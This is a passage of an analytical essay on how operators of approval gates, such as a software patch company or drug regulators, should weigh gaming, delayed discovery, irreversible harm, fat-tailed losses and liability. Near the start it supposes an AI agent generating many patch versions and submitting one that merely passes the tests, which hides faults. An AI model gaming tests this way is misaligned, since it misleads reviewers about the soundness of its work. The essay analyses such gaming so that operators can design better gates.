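Discovery, like an audit, depends on evidence that the gate didn't use. Suppose that half of the company's 10% monthly chance of discovery comes from new tests, which developers write in the same style as the old ones, and the other half comes from customer complaints. An honest mistake got past the gate by luck and may well fail the next test. A gamed patch may exploit a weakness that all the tests share, such as never restarting the program to check that it saved the data. If so, the patch will pass the new tests too, only a complaint can expose it, and h falls to about 5%.

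Faults can be concealed without anyone intending it. If an AI agent writes 100 versions of a patch and submits one that passes, any faults left in it are ones the tests can't detect.

Gaming does not always delay discovery. A patch that returns stored answers for the test inputs will fail as soon as a customer enters something else, which may happen sooner than an honest mistake in a rarely used feature would show up. The delay depends on how similar the later checks are to the gate.

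Studies of retracted scientific papers allow a rough comparison because they often separate misconduct from honest error. In *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors*, the median time from publication to retraction was 849 days for misconduct and 212 days for error, although only 15 of the 582 papers were in the error group. The medians in *Comprehensive analysis of retracted journal articles in the field of veterinary medicine* were 927 days for misconduct and 273 days for error. The gap was smaller in *Retractions in Rheumatology*, with 18 months for misconduct and 13 months for error.

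In nursing, by contrast, papers were retracted sooner for misconduct than for honest error. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* gives an average time to retraction of 1.42 years for misconduct and 2.33 for honest error, and attributes the short time for misconduct largely to mass retractions in 2023. Rheumatology had a similar wave that year, when 74 of its 105 retracted papers came from a single publisher, Hindawi. Gamed results may take longer to discover individually, but many may be discovered at once when someone recognizes what they have in common.

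Time to retraction is also longer than time to discovery. *A systematic review of ENT retractions*, which covers ear, nose and throat research, suggests that retractions for misconduct take longer because publishers need time to investigate. This makes the comparison weaker evidence about concealment. A cost estimate should still include investigation time in T, because a bad patch keeps doing damage until the company removes it.

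### What fraud examiners report

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a biennial study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers in 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection.

| Time to detection | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 |
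| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 |
| Over 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 |

These figures fit the straight-line model fairly well. Dividing each median loss by the midpoint of its time range gives between about $8,000 and $15,000 a month for every range up to five years. The rate doesn't fall steadily as frauds get longer, as it would if a large part of the loss were fixed. ACFE puts the typical rate at $9,400 a month. The schemes most like gaming an automated gate cause losses more slowly. False expense claims lasted a median of 18 months and cost $1,900 a month, while billing schemes lasted 14 months and cost $6,400 a month.

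A constant chance of discovery fits less well. Of the examiners' cases, 56% ended within a year, but only half of the remaining frauds ended in the second year and 41% of those still left ended in the third. A mixture of frauds that are easy and hard to discover would produce this decline. Retractions fit the model better. *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* reports a mean time to retraction of 32.9 months with a standard deviation of 34.2, and a constant monthly chance would make those two numbers nearly equal.

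Only 11% of the frauds in ACFE's cases involved no concealment, and the most common way to conceal a fraud was to create false paper documents. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as any other detection method. A forged invoice is designed to satisfy someone who checks invoices, but it doesn't stop a colleague or customer from reporting the forger.

The average loss was $1,457,000, 14 times the median of $104,000, even though ACFE capped the most extreme losses before calculating the average. Differences in duration can't explain this gap. In the patch company's model, where every fault has the same monthly loss and only duration varies, the median loss is $14,000 and the mean is $20,000. The amount stolen per month must therefore vary widely between frauds. An operator needs the mean to estimate its total losses, because 50 times the median would be far too low.

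The table can't show how much an employer would save by catching a given fraud sooner, because large schemes may last longer for other reasons. Owners and executives stole a median of $475,000 over 23 months, while ordinary employees stole $50,000 over eight months. At their rate of about $6,300 a month, employees would have stolen about $145,000 in 23 months. Most of the difference must therefore come from owners' and executives' greater access to money, which may also help them avoid detection.

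ACFE's sample is also selective. ACFE asked each examiner for the largest case they had investigated, and accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who committed the fraud. Small frauds are therefore underrepresented, and undetected frauds are missing.

Leaving out undetected cases can hide the effect of gaming almost completely. Suppose the patch company looks back at unsound patches it approved a year ago. Among those that engineers have since discovered, the honest mistakes took an average of 5.3 months to find and the gamed patches took 5.9, although the true averages are 10 and 20 months. These averages are too low because they leave out the slow cases, which are still undiscovered. The difference is clearer in the shares discovered, since engineers have found 72% of the honest mistakes and only 46% of the gamed patches. To calculate those shares,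 the company has to audit old approvals and estimate how many unsound ones remain.

### Does a late repair cost more?

A common claim in software engineering is that a defect costs many times more to repair if developers find it late. According to *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023), Barry Boehm and Victor Basili summarized the evidence by saying that a repair after delivery costs about 100 times as much as one during requirements and design. For small, non-critical systems, they put the ratio closer to 5 to 1.

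Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the claim to a 1976 article by Boehm and his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, which drew on large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. Nearly every later citation they checked led back to that book or related work. One report listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's used real project data, and four of the others were fictitious examples.

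In another popular version, which has an even weaker source, a repair that costs 1 unit during design costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. *Rubric*, an online note on the claim, traces these ratios to a textbook by Roger Pressman, who cited IBM course notes from 1981. Articles often credit them to a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", but the software newsletter Computer Things reports that Laurent Bossavit searched exhaustively for this study and that it does not exist.

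Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time and recorded when each defect entered the software and when they removed it. A coding error took a median of 10 minutes to deal with in code review, 13 in system testing and 16 in acceptance testing. The only statistically significant rise, from 8 minutes to 24, was for planning errors that developers found in unit testing.

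The study is good evidence against a hundredfold rise in projects like these, but it can't rule out a smaller one. The median time to fix a requirements error rose from 13 minutes in an early review to 33 in integration testing, but repair times varied so much that the increase was not statistically significant. All the teams used the Team Software Process, which stresses early reviews, and half of the projects lasted 61 days or less, so "late" often meant only a few weeks later. The data also stop at delivery, which matters more for a wrongful approval. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies showed steep rises well before delivery, and they accept that the effect may persist in very large systems.

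A later analysis, Jones's 2021 blog post *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, found a mild increase across 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project. Repair time grew roughly with the square root of the number of development phases between the mistake and its detection, so an error found four phases later took about twice as long to fix as one found in the next phase. This analysis is not fully independent of the 171-project study. The project belongs to a collection described in *The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021), its teams also used the Team Software Process, and Nichols worked on the 171-project study too.

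People still cite the old ratios. *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* (2026) uses several of them to argue for early checks on data labels, although it presents their application to labeling as a hypothesis.

For a gate operator, the dispute concerns only the cost of repair, not the damage a fault does while in use. Suppose a bad patch would cost the patch company $500 to repair straight away, and does $20,000 of damage over ten months. If the repair cost triples in that time, the delay adds $1,000 to the bill. If it rises a hundredfold, the repair costs $50,000, which is more than the damage. The company can find out which is closer by comparing its own repair bills for old and new faults.

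The monthly loss can also grow if other developers build on the faulty code. Suppose it starts at $2,000 and grows by 5% a month, and the company replaces all its code after five years. The average total loss is then about $35,000 when h is 10% and $112,000 when h is 5%. In this case, halving the chance of discovery roughly triples the loss, because the faults that last longest also do the most damage each month.

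## Harm that cannot be undone and the value of waiting

Discovering a bad patch stops the damage from growing, but some of it may be permanent. The irreversible part of a loss is what remains after the best available repair, plus what the repair costs. Suppose a faulty patch has done $20,000 of damage to customer records by the time an engineer notices. Restoring the backups costs $3,000 and recovers $15,000, so the irreversible part is the remaining $5,000 plus the $3,000 repair, or $8,000. If the patch had leaked the records to strangers instead, no repair would help, and the whole $20,000 would be irreversible.

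The threshold rule L/(L + B) does not account for this distinction because it allows only two choices, approving today or rejecting for good. An operator who can also wait for better evidence needs to know how much of the loss from approving now it could later undo.

### Approving now or later

Suppose the patch company receives a patch that changes how its program stores data. The patch is 90% likely to be sound, in which case it is worth $10,000 in each of two periods. If it is unsound, approving it destroys $100,000 worth of data for good. In thousands of dollars, approving it now is worth, on average,

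0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.

The company could instead wait one period for a test that always gives the right answer. It would lose the first period's benefit but would never approve an unsound patch. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than the positive value of approving now.

The simple threshold rule would approve this patch because, with L at 100 and B at 20, it requires only an 83.3% chance that the patch is sound. But when a perfect test is one period away, approving now is the best choice only if that chance is above 90.9%. Between those two figures, approving now is better than rejecting, but waiting for the test is better than either.

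Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made this argument about developing wild land. A developer who builds can't restore the wilderness after learning how valuable it was. Preserving the land therefore has an extra value, now called *option value* or quasi-option value, because the developer can still choose to build next year, with better information. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in another 1974 paper and called it the "irreversibility effect". The effect is clearest for all-or-nothing decisions such as a gate's verdict. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that it can fail under some assumptions about preferences when the decision is how much to invest.

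The option value comes entirely from the information. If no test were coming, approving the patch one period late would be worth 9 − 10 = −1, so the company would reject it and waiting would be worth nothing.

Suppose the company can withdraw the patch after the first period, which limits the loss from an unsound patch to 50. Approving now is then worth 18 − 5 = 13, which beats waiting.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule for business projects that can't be undone: commit only when deferring would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth. For the patch, let p be the chance that it is sound, g its benefit per period, d the fraction of unsound patches that the later test catches, and R the loss that remains if the company approves an unsound patch and then catches it. Provided that the company would approve whatever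 passes the later test, waiting is better when

(1 − p)dR > pg.

The left side is the loss waiting avoids, and the right side is the benefit it gives up. In the original example, 10 is greater than 9, so the company should wait. With withdrawal, R falls to 50 and the left side to 5.

### When submitters can prepare for the later test

Gaming lowers d. Suppose submitters have already shaped their patches to pass tests like the later one, which now catches only half of the unsound patches. Waiting is then worth

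0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 4,

which is less than the 8 from approving now. The later test would have to catch more than 90% of unsound patches to make waiting worthwhile.

| | Later test catches all unsound patches | Later test catches half |
|---|---|---|
| **Approve now, no withdrawal** | 8 | 8 |
| **Approve now, withdraw if caught** | 13 | 10.5 |
| **Wait one period** | 9 | 4 |

The company should still reject a gamed patch if gaming also lowers the chance that the patch is sound to 80%. In that case, approving it now without the right to withdraw loses 4 on average, and waiting for the weak test and approving whatever passes loses 2.

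Delay is useful only when it brings information that the submitter has not optimized against. Like an audit, a test run after the delay has to use evidence that the gate didn't. Announcing the test in advance can defeat its purpose, because submitters then have the whole waiting period to prepare.

Operators may delay anyway, to protect themselves. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator whom outsiders will judge in hindsight. Such a regulator limits or delays approvals even when no new information is coming. In the patch example, such a delay would lose a patch worth 8.

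### Rejection can be irreversible too

A patch that arrives a month late usually works as well as it would have on time, but a cancer drug may arrive after the patient has died. Suppose the submission in the example is a drug, and a fifth of the people it could have helped die during the waiting period. The second-period benefit falls from 10 to 8, so waiting for a perfect test is worth 7.2 instead of 9. Approving now is then the better choice, even though nobody can reverse the approval.

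In 2026 the FDA declined to approve RP1, a modified virus for treating melanoma. According to CBS News' *FDA blocked melanoma drug as confusion reigned under Makary*, tumors shrank or disappeared in a third of the 140 people in its trial. One hospital oncology director estimated that the drug could save as many as 2,500 of the 8,500 Americans expected to die of melanoma that year, if it worked as well as it had in the trial. That was very uncertain, because the company had ignored the FDA's repeated suggestions to change the trial's design, and other oncologists thought the agency's concerns were legitimate. As in the threshold rule, the deaths from delay are weighted by the chance that the drug works.

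Regulatory caution has been valuable in some cases and may have been unnecessary in others. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, credit US regulators with averting severe harm by keeping out thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. They also note that the US banned cyclamate sweeteners despite limited evidence of harm in countries that allowed them.

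### Approving provisionally

Sometimes the only way to learn whether a submission is sound is to use it, so waiting brings no information. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) studies this case, measuring irreversibility by the cost of undoing an approval. It proves that a regulator should sometimes approve a project that it expects to do harm on average, as long as the cost of undoing the approval is low enough. For example, a patch with a 60% chance of being sound would lose 28 on average if the company could never withdraw it. If early withdrawal limits the loss from an unsound patch to 25, approving it gains 2 on average.

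Even with the right to withdraw a bad patch, the operator has reason to do so only if the harm still to come exceeds the cost of removal. Ottaviani and Wickelgren point out that a submitter can exploit this by making its project harder to undo. They suggest that Facebook did so after regulators approved its purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, by starting to integrate the two services, which made a breakup costlier. A contributor to the patch company could do the same with a patch that converts stored data to a format the old version can't read. If that raised the loss after withdrawal from 50 to 100, approving the patch would be worth 8 instead of 13, and waiting for a perfect test would again be better. The company can protect itself by requiring a tested way to reverse every patch.

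The company can also release each patch to a tenth of its customers first. If customer complaints are the only way to discover a fault, this doesn't reduce the average loss. A typical fault would do $200 of damage a month instead of $2,000, but with a tenth as many customers to complain, it would last 100 months on average instead of ten, so the total would still be $20,000. Moving to a full release after one month doesn't change that average. A limited release saves money if the company watches the first customers more closely than it could watch everyone. If close monitoring kept the chance of discovery at 10% a month, the average loss during a limited release would fall to $2,000.

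### Accelerated approval of cancer drugs

The FDA has approved drugs provisionally since 1992 through its accelerated approval program. A company can get a drug for a serious disease approved on a proxy, an early measure such as how often tumors shrink, if the FDA considers it reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the benefit doesn't appear. The follow-up studies show what happened to drugs that passed on the proxy, but they don't show that companies shaped their results to exploit it.

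*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) followed 167 approved uses of cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 61% to regular approval, 19% had been withdrawn and 20% were still provisional. The median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years. Tumor response was the main measure in 84% of the original trials for the uses that had been converted or withdrawn.

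The share of approvals withdrawn differs from the share that were wrongful. Of the 31 withdrawals, 12 were for lack of benefit, ten were for concerns about safety or efficacy, and nine happened because no confirmatory data had arrived. Some of those nine drugs may have worked, and conversion to regular approval doesn't prove that a drug helps patients live longer or better.

In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) found that only 20 of 46 cancer drug uses granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017 had shown an improvement in survival or quality of life in confirmatory trials after more than five years. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval. Of the 26 without a demonstrated benefit, at most ten had been withdrawn.

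One reason is that the later test often used another proxy. Of the 48 conversions Liu and colleagues examined, 19 were based on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival (the time before a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies), and seven on tumor response. The FDA converted the last one despite a negative trial. If a drug shrinks tumors without prolonging life, a second trial that measures tumors may not reveal the problem. This resembles the weak later test in the patch example, although it can happen without anyone gaming anything. The missing evidence doesn't prove that all 26 approvals were wrong, since seven were still awaiting a final decision and some patients may value slower tumor growth in itself.

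*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effects on patients and spending in Medicare, the US insurance program for older people. About 179,000 patients received early access to drugs for 90 uses approved between 2012 and 2020. They gained an estimated 76,000 years of life, which would have been lost if a regulator had refused all 90 uses to avoid the failures. Three uses, one in melanoma and two in lung cancer, provided 68% of the gain. The estimated additional cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained.

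About 30,000 of the patients received drugs for uses that were later withdrawn, at an extra cost of $2.9 billion, or roughly $95,000 each. Withdrawal protected future patients but couldn't return the money or let past patients try a different treatment earlier. In breast cancer, uses without a survival benefit took an average of 36 months to reach conversion or withdrawal, compared with 16 months for uses with one, so more patients received drugs that didn't prolong life. When Naci and colleagues capped early access at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per year of life gained fell to about $179,000.

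Withdrawals seem to have become faster. Liu and colleagues report that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 for drugs approved between 2013 and 2017. Some of that fall must be an artifact, because a study published in 2024 couldn't include a drug approved in 2017 and withdrawn ten years later.

A company that is already selling a drug also has little reason to hurry a trial that could end its sales. Similarly, in the model by Figueroa and colleagues, a firm has no incentive to investigate if the regulator allows its product while the harm is unknown and imposes a fine once the harm is proven. Starting the trial before approval helps. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, found that conversion to full approval took a median of 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running and 5.6 years when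 it wasn't. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA require companies to start these trials before approval or within a set time afterward. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* counts 67 US approvals still awaiting verification, 18 of them overdue.

The FDA gave Zepzelca accelerated approval in June 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had worsened after chemotherapy, because the drug shrank tumors. In the confirmatory trial, median survival was 8.7 months with Zepzelca and 10.7 months with standard chemotherapy, according to *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026). The FDA withdrew the approval on September 30, 2026, more than six years after granting it. Even here the loss is hard to estimate, because fewer patients had severe side effects from treatment with Zepzelca (35%)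 than with chemotherapy (64%).

Five days earlier, Merck and Daiichi Sankyo had withdrawn their application for accelerated approval of ifinatamab deruxtecan, after the FDA found the data from a mid-stage trial insufficient. Choudhury reports in *Merck, Daiichi pull US application for second partnered cancer therapy* that a larger trial comparing the drug with chemotherapy had nearly finished enrolling patients. Waiting is more attractive here than it was for Zepzelca because better evidence is closer. But if the drug works, the delay will have harmed patients who die before the results arrive.

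## Rare, very large losses and submitters who aim for them

An average loss of $20,000 simplifies the calculation, but that average is hard to estimate when a sample of past losses can miss the few very large ones.

The usual model for such losses is the Pareto distribution. With a minimum loss of $10,000,

chance that a loss exceeds x = (10,000 / x)^α.

The exponent α is the *tail index*. Very large losses are more common when it is lower. *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty* (2009) gives the mean as the minimum loss times α/(α − 1) when α is above 1. With a minimum loss of $10,000, a tail index of 1.2 gives a median loss of about $17,800 and a mean of $60,000. At 1.05 the median rises only to about $19,400, but the mean rises to $210,000. At 1 or below the mean is infinite, so the average of past losses never settles on a value, however many losses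 the operator records.

Suppose an operator estimates its mean loss by averaging its last 50 losses, which come from a distribution with a tail index of 1.2 and a true mean of $60,000. Only one loss in 250 exceeds $1 million, but those losses account for 40% of the mean. About 82% of samples of 50 contain no loss that large, and those samples average about $36,000. Overall, roughly five samples in six fall short of the true mean. Halving the typical error in the average takes 64 times as many observations, compared with four times as many for ordinary losses.

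Wars show the same pattern. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) estimates that the true mean number of victims in large conflicts is three to four times the observed average, and that 96% of conflicts with more than 10,000 victims fall below the mean. It recommends estimating the tail index first and calculating the mean from it, because the index is easier to estimate. With 50 losses, the estimate of the index is still imprecise. If the true index is 1.2, the estimate could easily be 1.03 or 1.37, giving a mean of $343,000 or $37,000.

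### How heavy the tails are in practice

Some of the best recent loss data come from decentralized finance (DeFi), financial services that run as programs on a blockchain. These programs release money to any transaction that meets their coded conditions, so many of the losses are wrongful approvals by an automated gate. The data also include insider theft and stolen credentials. *Pricing the DeFi Tail* (Bundi, 2026) covers 1,075 losses between February 2020 and May 2026. The median loss was $0.5 million, the mean was $8.79 million and the largest was $624 million.

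The table converts Bundi's estimates, and two older ones cited for comparison, to the tail index used above.

| Losses | Estimated tail index |
|---|---|
| DeFi lending, exchanges, yield products and stablecoins | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| DeFi derivatives | 0.7 |
| DeFi bridges, which move assets between blockchains | 0.5 |
| Bank operational losses, by business line | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 |

These estimates are rough. The bridge estimate is based on 20 large losses, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 1.7. Removing the largest loss from the lending data raises the lending index from 1.3 to 2.9.

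Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to search cyber-insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for incidents that hit several organizations. It found more than 150, and they measured each by its number of victims, weighted by year. The tail index was about 0.74, so an incident ten times as large is only about 5.5 times as rare. If dollar losses followed the same pattern, each step up in size would add more to the average than the one before, and the mean would be infinite. But victim counts are only a proxy for dollars, and the extrapolation is very uncertain. Henderson and colleagues expect an incident 100 times the size of the largest in their data about once in 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years.

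Neither study proves that the mean is infinite, because a lognormal distribution, which always has a finite mean, fits the data about as well in both. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can be certain any real dataset comes from an infinite-mean model. The possibility still matters to an operator who relies on pooling losses with others. *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (2026) explains that sharing normally makes losses less variable but can leave participants worse off when the mean is infinite.

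### Expected shortfall

Suppose 99% of the patch company's items would each cost $10,000 if wrongly approved, and 1% would each cost $1,010,000. The average loss is still $20,000.

Banks have often described such risks with *value at risk*, the loss that an outcome stays below with a given probability. At the 95% level it is $10,000 here, exactly as if the large items didn't exist. *Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the cases beyond that point. Large items make up a fifth of the worst 5%, so the expected shortfall is

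0.8 × $10,000 + 0.2 × $1,010,000 = $210,000.

According to *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* (2026), expected shortfall has replaced value at risk as the official measure for banks' minimum capital. *Informative Risk Measures in the Banking Industry* (2025) gives 97.5% as the level for market risk.

The mean is enough for setting a threshold if the company can absorb any month's losses. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst months, also helps when the company has to decide how much cash to hold, how much insurance to buy or how many risky patches to approve at once. With 50 false accepts a month, about 60% of months contain no large loss and cost $500,000. The mean is $1 million, but the worst 5% of months average about $2.8 million. Expected shortfall is also hard to estimate, because it requires data on the rarest losses, and it is infinite whenever the mean is.

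### Submitters choose the valuable items

Honest mistakes may occur on large and small items alike, but people who game a gate choose which items to game. If every item has the same chance of passing and takes the same effort to submit, they will choose the ones that benefit them most. When the operator also loses most on those items, the average loss from past mistakes underestimates the average loss from gamed approvals.

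If one in five gamed approvals is a large item, the average gamed loss is $210,000 instead of $20,000. In general,

average gamed loss = average loss + Cov(g, L) / average g,

where L is the loss from an item and g is the chance that someone games it and gets it approved. The covariance is zero if gaming has nothing to do with size. Here large items are about 25 times as likely to be gamed as small ones, which adds $190,000. If ten of the month's 50 false accepts are gamed and the other 40 are honest mistakes, the monthly cost is $2.9 million instead of $1 million.

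The $210,000 equals the expected shortfall because the submitters spread their effort evenly over only the costliest 5% of items, and expected shortfall is the average loss over those same items. An operator can therefore use expected shortfall to estimate the cost of targeted gaming before any has happened. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.2, the expected shortfall is about $730,000, or 12 times the mean loss.

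There is little direct evidence that attackers choose targets by value. Bundi notes that DeFi losses have become less frequent since an early wave of scams and have moved toward "larger, more concentrated targets". Bridges account for 6% of the losses by number and 34% of the money lost. This is consistent with attackers choosing by value, but any failure at a bridge would cost more because bridges hold large pools of assets.

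Whether submitters game high-stakes approvals more often depends on what they gain. A false insurance claim pays the claimant roughly what it costs the insurer. An ineffective drug with a bigger market earns more and reaches more patients. But a contributor who gets $100 for any merged patch has no reason to aim for the payment code, and will probably look for whatever is easiest to fake. A thief who wants access to the payment system has a reason to target that code. The company would create a similar incentive if it paid more for important patches without testing them more strictly.

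Targeting can also make bad months worse, because a wave of targeted gaming raises both the number and the size of losses. *Bayesian Extreme Value Theory with Hawkes-AR-Gumbel Dependence for Extreme CVaR Estimation* (2026) points out that the standard bank model treats the two as independent, and so underestimates the worst totals when they rise together. A month with 50 extra gamed approvals would cost the patch company another $10.5 million.

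### Thresholds that depend on the stakes

Like the bank in Elkan's card example, the patch company needs different thresholds for large and small items. Suppose wrongly rejecting a small patch costs the usual $200 and wrongly rejecting a large one costs $10,000, because it delays an important feature. The rule L/(L + B) then requires small patches to be 98.0% likely to be sound and large ones 99.0%.

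About 86 of the company's 8,600 approvals are large items. If all 50 false accepts are honest mistakes, an average of 0.5 large items are unsound. The large items are then 99.4% sound, and the company should approve them. If ten of the false accepts are gamed and two of those ten are large, an average of 2.4 large items are unsound. The large items are then only 97.2% sound, and the company should reject them unless it has a better test. The small patches are still 99.4% sound, well above their threshold.

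| Policy when ten approvals are gamed | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Approve all 8,600 | $2.9 million |
| Reject all 8,600 | $2.5 million |
| Approve the small patches and reject the large ones | $1.3 million |

An operator who looked only at the averages would shut the gate, although nearly all of the patches are worth approving.

Deterrence also requires stricter tests for valuable items. The break-even false-accept rate is the cost of submitting divided by the gain from approval, so an item worth 100 times as much to the submitter needs a rate 100 times lower, unless the cost of submitting rises too. The company should judge the stakes from the code a patch changes rather than the submitter's description, because a submitter could label a change to the payment system as a typo fix.

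### Can the tail outweigh everything else?

If very large losses are possible and nobody knows how likely they are, they might outweigh every other item in a cost-benefit calculation. The best-known argument for this comes from Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. It has four premises:

1. People are risk-averse, and the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.
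2. Nobody knows the scale of the possible damage, and people have to estimate it from a finite number of observations. For climate change, the scale is roughly how much warming a given rise in greenhouse gases causes.
3. Prior knowledge does not rule out very large values of that scale.
4. There is no limit on the total damage.

The second and third premises produce the fat tail. Even if outcomes would follow a thin-tailed normal distribution at any known scale, averaging over all the possible scales gives a much heavier tail. More observations make it thinner, but no finite number removes the fat tail. Similarly, if losses are Pareto and an analyst assigns a 90% chance to a tail index of 1.2 and a 10% chance to 0.8, the expected loss is infinite.

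Under the first and fourth premises, as disasters get larger, their harm grows faster than their probability falls, so the expected value of protecting one more unit of future consumption is infinite. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". He avoided the infinity by assuming a minimum level of consumption, but the expected value can still become arbitrarily large as that minimum falls, and nobody knows where to set it.

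Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, a draft reply, disputed several of the premises. The first implies that society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance that it would hit Earth. He thought it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so. He disputed the third by arguing that ice-core records put an upper limit on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. He also pointed out that the theorem includes no policies. If no policy can prevent the worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect the choice between policies.

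Fat tails alone are also not enough to make the sum infinite, because that depends on both how fat the tails are and how risk-averse people are. From data on economic collapses, Nordhaus concluded that risk aversion would have to be at least 4 on the usual scale, while Weitzman considered 2 plausible. Nordhaus's threshold appears to be one too high, because his formula uses the exponent of the probability density, but his data give the exponent of the cumulative probability, which is larger by one. For declines in output of more than 70%, he estimated an exponent of only 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75. This part of his reply is therefore weaker than it looks, because the estimate leaves little margin above 2.

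Weitzman had answered an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He argued that even without infinities, the results would depend heavily on how economists model extreme damage. For example, subtracting climate damage from welfare, instead of multiplying consumption by a damage factor, led to much stricter recommended limits on emissions even with no uncertainty. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

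### When the operator can limit the loss

The fourth premise fails for most gates, because a bad patch can't destroy more than the company and its customers have at stake. Weitzman accepted that the problem doesn't arise when we firmly know in advance that total damage is limited, and that fat tails matter less when only a small part of someone's assets is exposed.

A limit on the size of a loss makes the average finite, but the average can still depend on the limit chosen. The table shows the average Pareto loss when the minimum loss is $10,000 and no loss can exceed the stated maximum.

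| Tail index | No limit | $100 million limit | $10 million limit | $1 million limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $60,000 | $52,000 | $47,000 | $40,000 |
| 1.05 | $210,000 | $84,000 | $68,000 | $51,000 |
| 1.0 | Infinite | $102,000 | $79,000 | $56,000 |
| 0.8 | Infinite | $275,000 | $159,000 | $86,000 |

With a $1 million limit, the highest average is only about twice the lowest, so an operator who can't measure the tail index can still get a usable estimate by limiting what each approval can affect. For instance, the patch company could split its customer records into separate databases and let each patch access only one.

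Bundi's results for bridges show how much a limit on the size of a single loss can matter. With each loss capped at the assets in the largest bridge, the modeled loss that would be exceeded in only one year in a thousand was 32.5% of the assets held in all bridges. Removing the cap raised it to 673 times those assets, which is impossible.

Nordhaus suggests a way to check whether the tail still determines a decision. A planner who bans buildings within 100 meters of a fault line, based on the worst earthquake in a century, can repeat the analysis with rarer earthquakes and see whether the distance settles or keeps growing. The patch company can likewise recalculate its threshold with loss limits of $1 million, $10 million and $100 million. At a tail index of 1.2 and a false-reject cost of $200, the threshold stays between 99.5% and 99.6%. At 0.8, it rises from 99.8% to 99.9%, which cuts the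 number of unsound patches the company can tolerate by more than half. In that case, lowering the limit is likely to be more useful than refining the estimate of the tail.

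## Legal liability and who bears the loss

The patch company's $20,000 covers only what a false accept costs the company itself. Its customers lose money too, and the company pays for their losses only if someone traces them to the patch and a court or a settlement makes it pay. Its expected liability is

chance of discovery × chance of liability once discovered × damages and penalties.

Suppose the average false accept costs customers $30,000. If customers trace 40% of those losses to the company, and the company has to pay half of the traced amount, its expected liability per false accept is 0.4 × 0.5 × $30,000, or $6,000. The customers bear the other $24,000.

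| Losses counted | Loss per false accept | Approve if p is above | Unsound patches tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own | $20,000 | 99.0% | 1 in 101 |
| The company's own plus expected liability | $26,000 | 99.2% | 1 in 131 |
| Everyone's | $50,000 | 99.6% | 1 in 251 |

A company that counts only what it expects to pay will tolerate almost twice as many unsound patches as it would if it bore all the harm. The gap widens when faults take a long time to find, because the deadline for suing can pass first. Legal fees narrow it a little, since the company usually pays its own lawyers even when it wins.

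### When a weak gate is negligent

Liability often depends on whether the operator was careless. The best-known test for carelessness comes from US judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner was at fault if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of an accident times the resulting loss, and the court decided that someone should have been aboard during working hours.

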